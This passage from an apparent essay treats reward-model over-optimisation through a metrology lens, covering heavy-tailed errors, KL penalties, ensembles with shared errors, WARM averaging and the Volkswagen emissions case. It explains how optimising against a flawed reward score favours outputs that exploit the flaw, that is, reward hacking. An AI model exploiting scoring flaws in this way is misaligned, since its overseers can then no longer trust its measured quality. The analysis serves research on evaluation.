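For a score of 4.6, this interval runs from 0.9 to 3.7. It contains the value 95% of the time for the winner, as it does for any other answer. The calculation already uses the winner's score, and under these assumptions, knowing that 999 other answers scored lower adds no information about the winner. This fully resolves the example, and the machinist did the same when estimating 1000.005 mm from a reading of 1000.010 mm.

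But the remedy depends on the prior, and ordinary answers are a poor test of the prior. If the developer believes that values have a standard deviation of 2 when it is really 1, the interval becomes $0.8s\pm1.79$. It misses only 3% of the time on unselected answers, which is better than promised, but 28% of the time on the best of 1,000. The developer could still catch the mistake from the spread of the scores, which is 1.4 but would be 2.2 if the prior were right. This check works only if they know how large the errors are.

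A prior also describes outputs that existed before anyone optimised. Volkswagen's engineers made a new kind of car rather than selecting from a fixed batch, so no study of earlier diesels would have given the right distribution for the gap between the new car's laboratory and road emissions.

### Rare, large errors

The normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the outcome of optimising for a measurement depends strongly on this property. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every $t > 0$.

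Suppose value and error are independent, and a developer keeps only outputs that score above some threshold. If the error has a light enough tail, as in a normal distribution, and value has no upper limit, the average value of those outputs grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the value, the average value falls back to what it was without selection. This is because a very high score then almost always comes from a very large error, and so gives hardly any information about value.

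An invented example shows how this can happen in a batch of ordinary size. Keep the normal errors, but let one answer in 200, at random, hit a flaw in the scoring that adds 10 points. The winner's average value is about 1.3 for the best of 40 answers, 1.1 for the best of 100 and 0.8 for the best of 1,000, because nearly every batch of 1,000 contains a few answers that hit the flaw, and one of them wins. A developer who had checked the scoring on 100 ordinary answers would have had a 61% chance of not meeting the flaw at all. (A fixed bonus isn't strictly a heavy tail, and with a large enough batch the value would start to rise again.)

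A Bayesian who knew about the flaw would still give intervals with the right coverage. Given a score of 12, they would estimate the value at about 1, while the earlier formula would give 6. Smith and Winkler's argument is therefore still consistent with heavy tails, but the remedy then depends on the part of the error distribution that ordinary outputs reveal least. Even a correct calculation may show only that the selection achieved very little.

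Developers often try to limit the damage by penalising a system for moving far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors a system can raise its average score as much as it likes at almost no cost in KL divergence. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has an error of 10,000 points, which raises the average score by 10. If the original system produced such answers once in 100 million, the cost is about

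$$0.001\times\ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-8}}\approx0.012\ \text{nats}.$$

Picking the best of 1,000 costs 5.9.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed better behaved than this. The scores that one 7-billion-parameter model gave to 16,000 answers from a language model looked approximately normal. Kwa and colleagues also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. A system that used the highest-scoring string for 1% of its answers would have gained less than 0.03 points while diverging from the original language model by about 13 nats. The models were small by current standards, and no search can cover every possible string, so this is only moderate evidence about the systems developers use now.

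Light tails also help only if errors are independent of value. In one of the paper's counterexamples, values follow a standard normal distribution. Mediocre outputs, those with values between −1 and 1, have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other outputs have no error. The error averages zero at every level of value, so the score is unbiased. Yet nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre outputs, because error can raise only their scores. Kwa and colleagues say that the average value of the selected outputs tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, because the better mediocre outputs need slightly smaller errors to reach the same high score, but it still can't grow as it does with independent errors.

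They think this kind of dependence probably explains why the gold score fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, even though reward models seem to have light tails. Optimising for the proxy score may produce features that raise it but lower the gold score. *Chasing the Tail*, the 2025 paper that traced the damage mainly to misjudged good answers, supports a similar explanation, because in both cases the result depends on how the proxy scores the outputs that selection favours.

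### Judges with the same faults

Many developers train several reward models and combine their scores. Suppose there are five, each with an error variance of 1, and a fraction $\rho$ of that variance comes from an error they all share. The variance of the error in their average score is

$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{5}.$$

The models' disagreement reflects only the part of their error that they don't share, so a developer who estimates the uncertainty of the average from it will get $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/5}$.

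| Shared fraction $\rho$ | Uncertainty estimated from disagreement | Actual standard deviation of the error | Error in the best of 1,000 | Value of the best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

In the bottom row, the five models agree closely but share an error, like resistors calibrated against the same faulty standard, and selecting with all five gains hardly more than selecting with one.

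Early experiments gave mixed results. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a gold model as the reference. Optimising for either the lowest score in a group of reward models or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement practically eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models which did equally well on ordinary answers could disagree about the answers that optimisation produced. Groups whose members came from separate pretraining runs (the first and longest stage of training) did better than groups whose members differed only in the final stage. But neither kind eliminated over-optimisation, because all the members made some of the same mistakes, and taking the lowest score doesn't protect against a mistake that raises every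 score.

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, later averaged the parameters of several reward models to make a single one. A system trained with it won 79.4% of comparisons against a system trained with an ordinary reward model. The averaging is supposed to keep what the separate runs learn in common and discard what is peculiar to each. If so, it should remove accidental errors but leave shared ones.

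Tests of a Volkswagen in five laboratories would have formed an ensemble with a large $\rho$. The road test used less accurate instruments but was a better check, because the software didn't affect it in the same way. For AI judges, the equivalent would be a different kind of check, such as running a program to see whether it works or asking a doctor to review a medical answer, rather than adding another model trained on similar text.

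### Anchors, units and disagreement

Steel bars and AI outputs also differ in ways that have less to do with optimisation. Measurements of a steel bar can be traced through a chain of calibrations to the SI, but a judge of helpfulness has no comparable reference. Without one, it is hard to tell whether scores have risen because answers improved or because a new version of the judge is more lenient.

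Anchoring a measurement to a reference standard gives less protection than it seems to, though. Thompson and colleagues checked their exhaust flow meters against a reference traceable to NIST, and grams and kilometres were well defined in the laboratory too. Traceability ensured that a measured gram matched the standard unit, but it didn't ensure that driving on rollers resembled driving on a road.

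Evaluators can also make their own anchors, such as a set of answers whose scores experts have agreed on, much as NIST certifies reference materials. However, such a set may stop working once it is published, because developers can then train on the reference answers, which makes a system's score on them weak evidence about its other answers. A reference bar doesn't have this problem and stays useful when everyone knows its certified length. Keeping the set of answers secret helps, but makes the scores harder for outsiders to check.

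A judge's scores have no unit, which causes a different problem. Road and laboratory emissions are both measured in grams per kilometre, so it is meaningful to say that one is 30 times the other. An answer that a judge scores 8 out of 10 need not be twice as good as one scored 4, and even whether the average rises or falls can depend on the scale. If a judge scores two answers 5 and 5 before training, and 1 and 8 afterwards, the average falls from 5 to 4.5. But if the squares of these scores are a fairer measure of quality, average quality rises from 25 to 32.5.

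Counting avoids this because stretching the scale doesn't change the share of questions on which a judge prefers the new answer. In this example, the judge prefers the new answer on one question and the old answer on the other. But the count doesn't show how much worse the bad answer is, which may be what a user most needs to know. Where answers have observable consequences, such as a program crashing, evaluators can count those instead.

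Disagreement about the objective is harder to deal with than vagueness. Specifying the objective in more detail removes vagueness, but it may only make a conflict of interests clearer. The machinist's customers may want different diameters, but each can order the one they need. A ministry, however, has to choose one mathematics test for every school, and a developer usually trains one model for people who want different things from it.

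The European margin for portable instruments is an example. Everyone involved knew what 80 milligrams per kilometre meant. A generous margin lets some dirty cars pass, while having no margin fails some clean cars because of instrument error, so the choice of margin decides who bears the risk. According to DieselNet, the EU's General Court ruled in December 2018 that the Commission had no authority to introduce the multiples by the procedure it used. The Parliament then wanted to abolish them by the end of September 2022, but the Council, which represents the member states, objected that the instruments were still too inaccurate. They had not agreed by April 2021.

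Metrologists can reply that they also settle many things by convention, from the length of the metre to the consensus value of the kilogram. Such conventions succeed because nearly everyone gains from sharing one and few people care which number it is. The parties to the emissions dispute cared a great deal about the number, but none of their proposals would have excused a car that emitted 15 times the limit, so they could disagree about the margin and still agree that the first Volkswagen had failed. There is no similar agreement about arithmetic drills that improve calculation and weaken proofs, and metrology has no method for choosing between the two skills.
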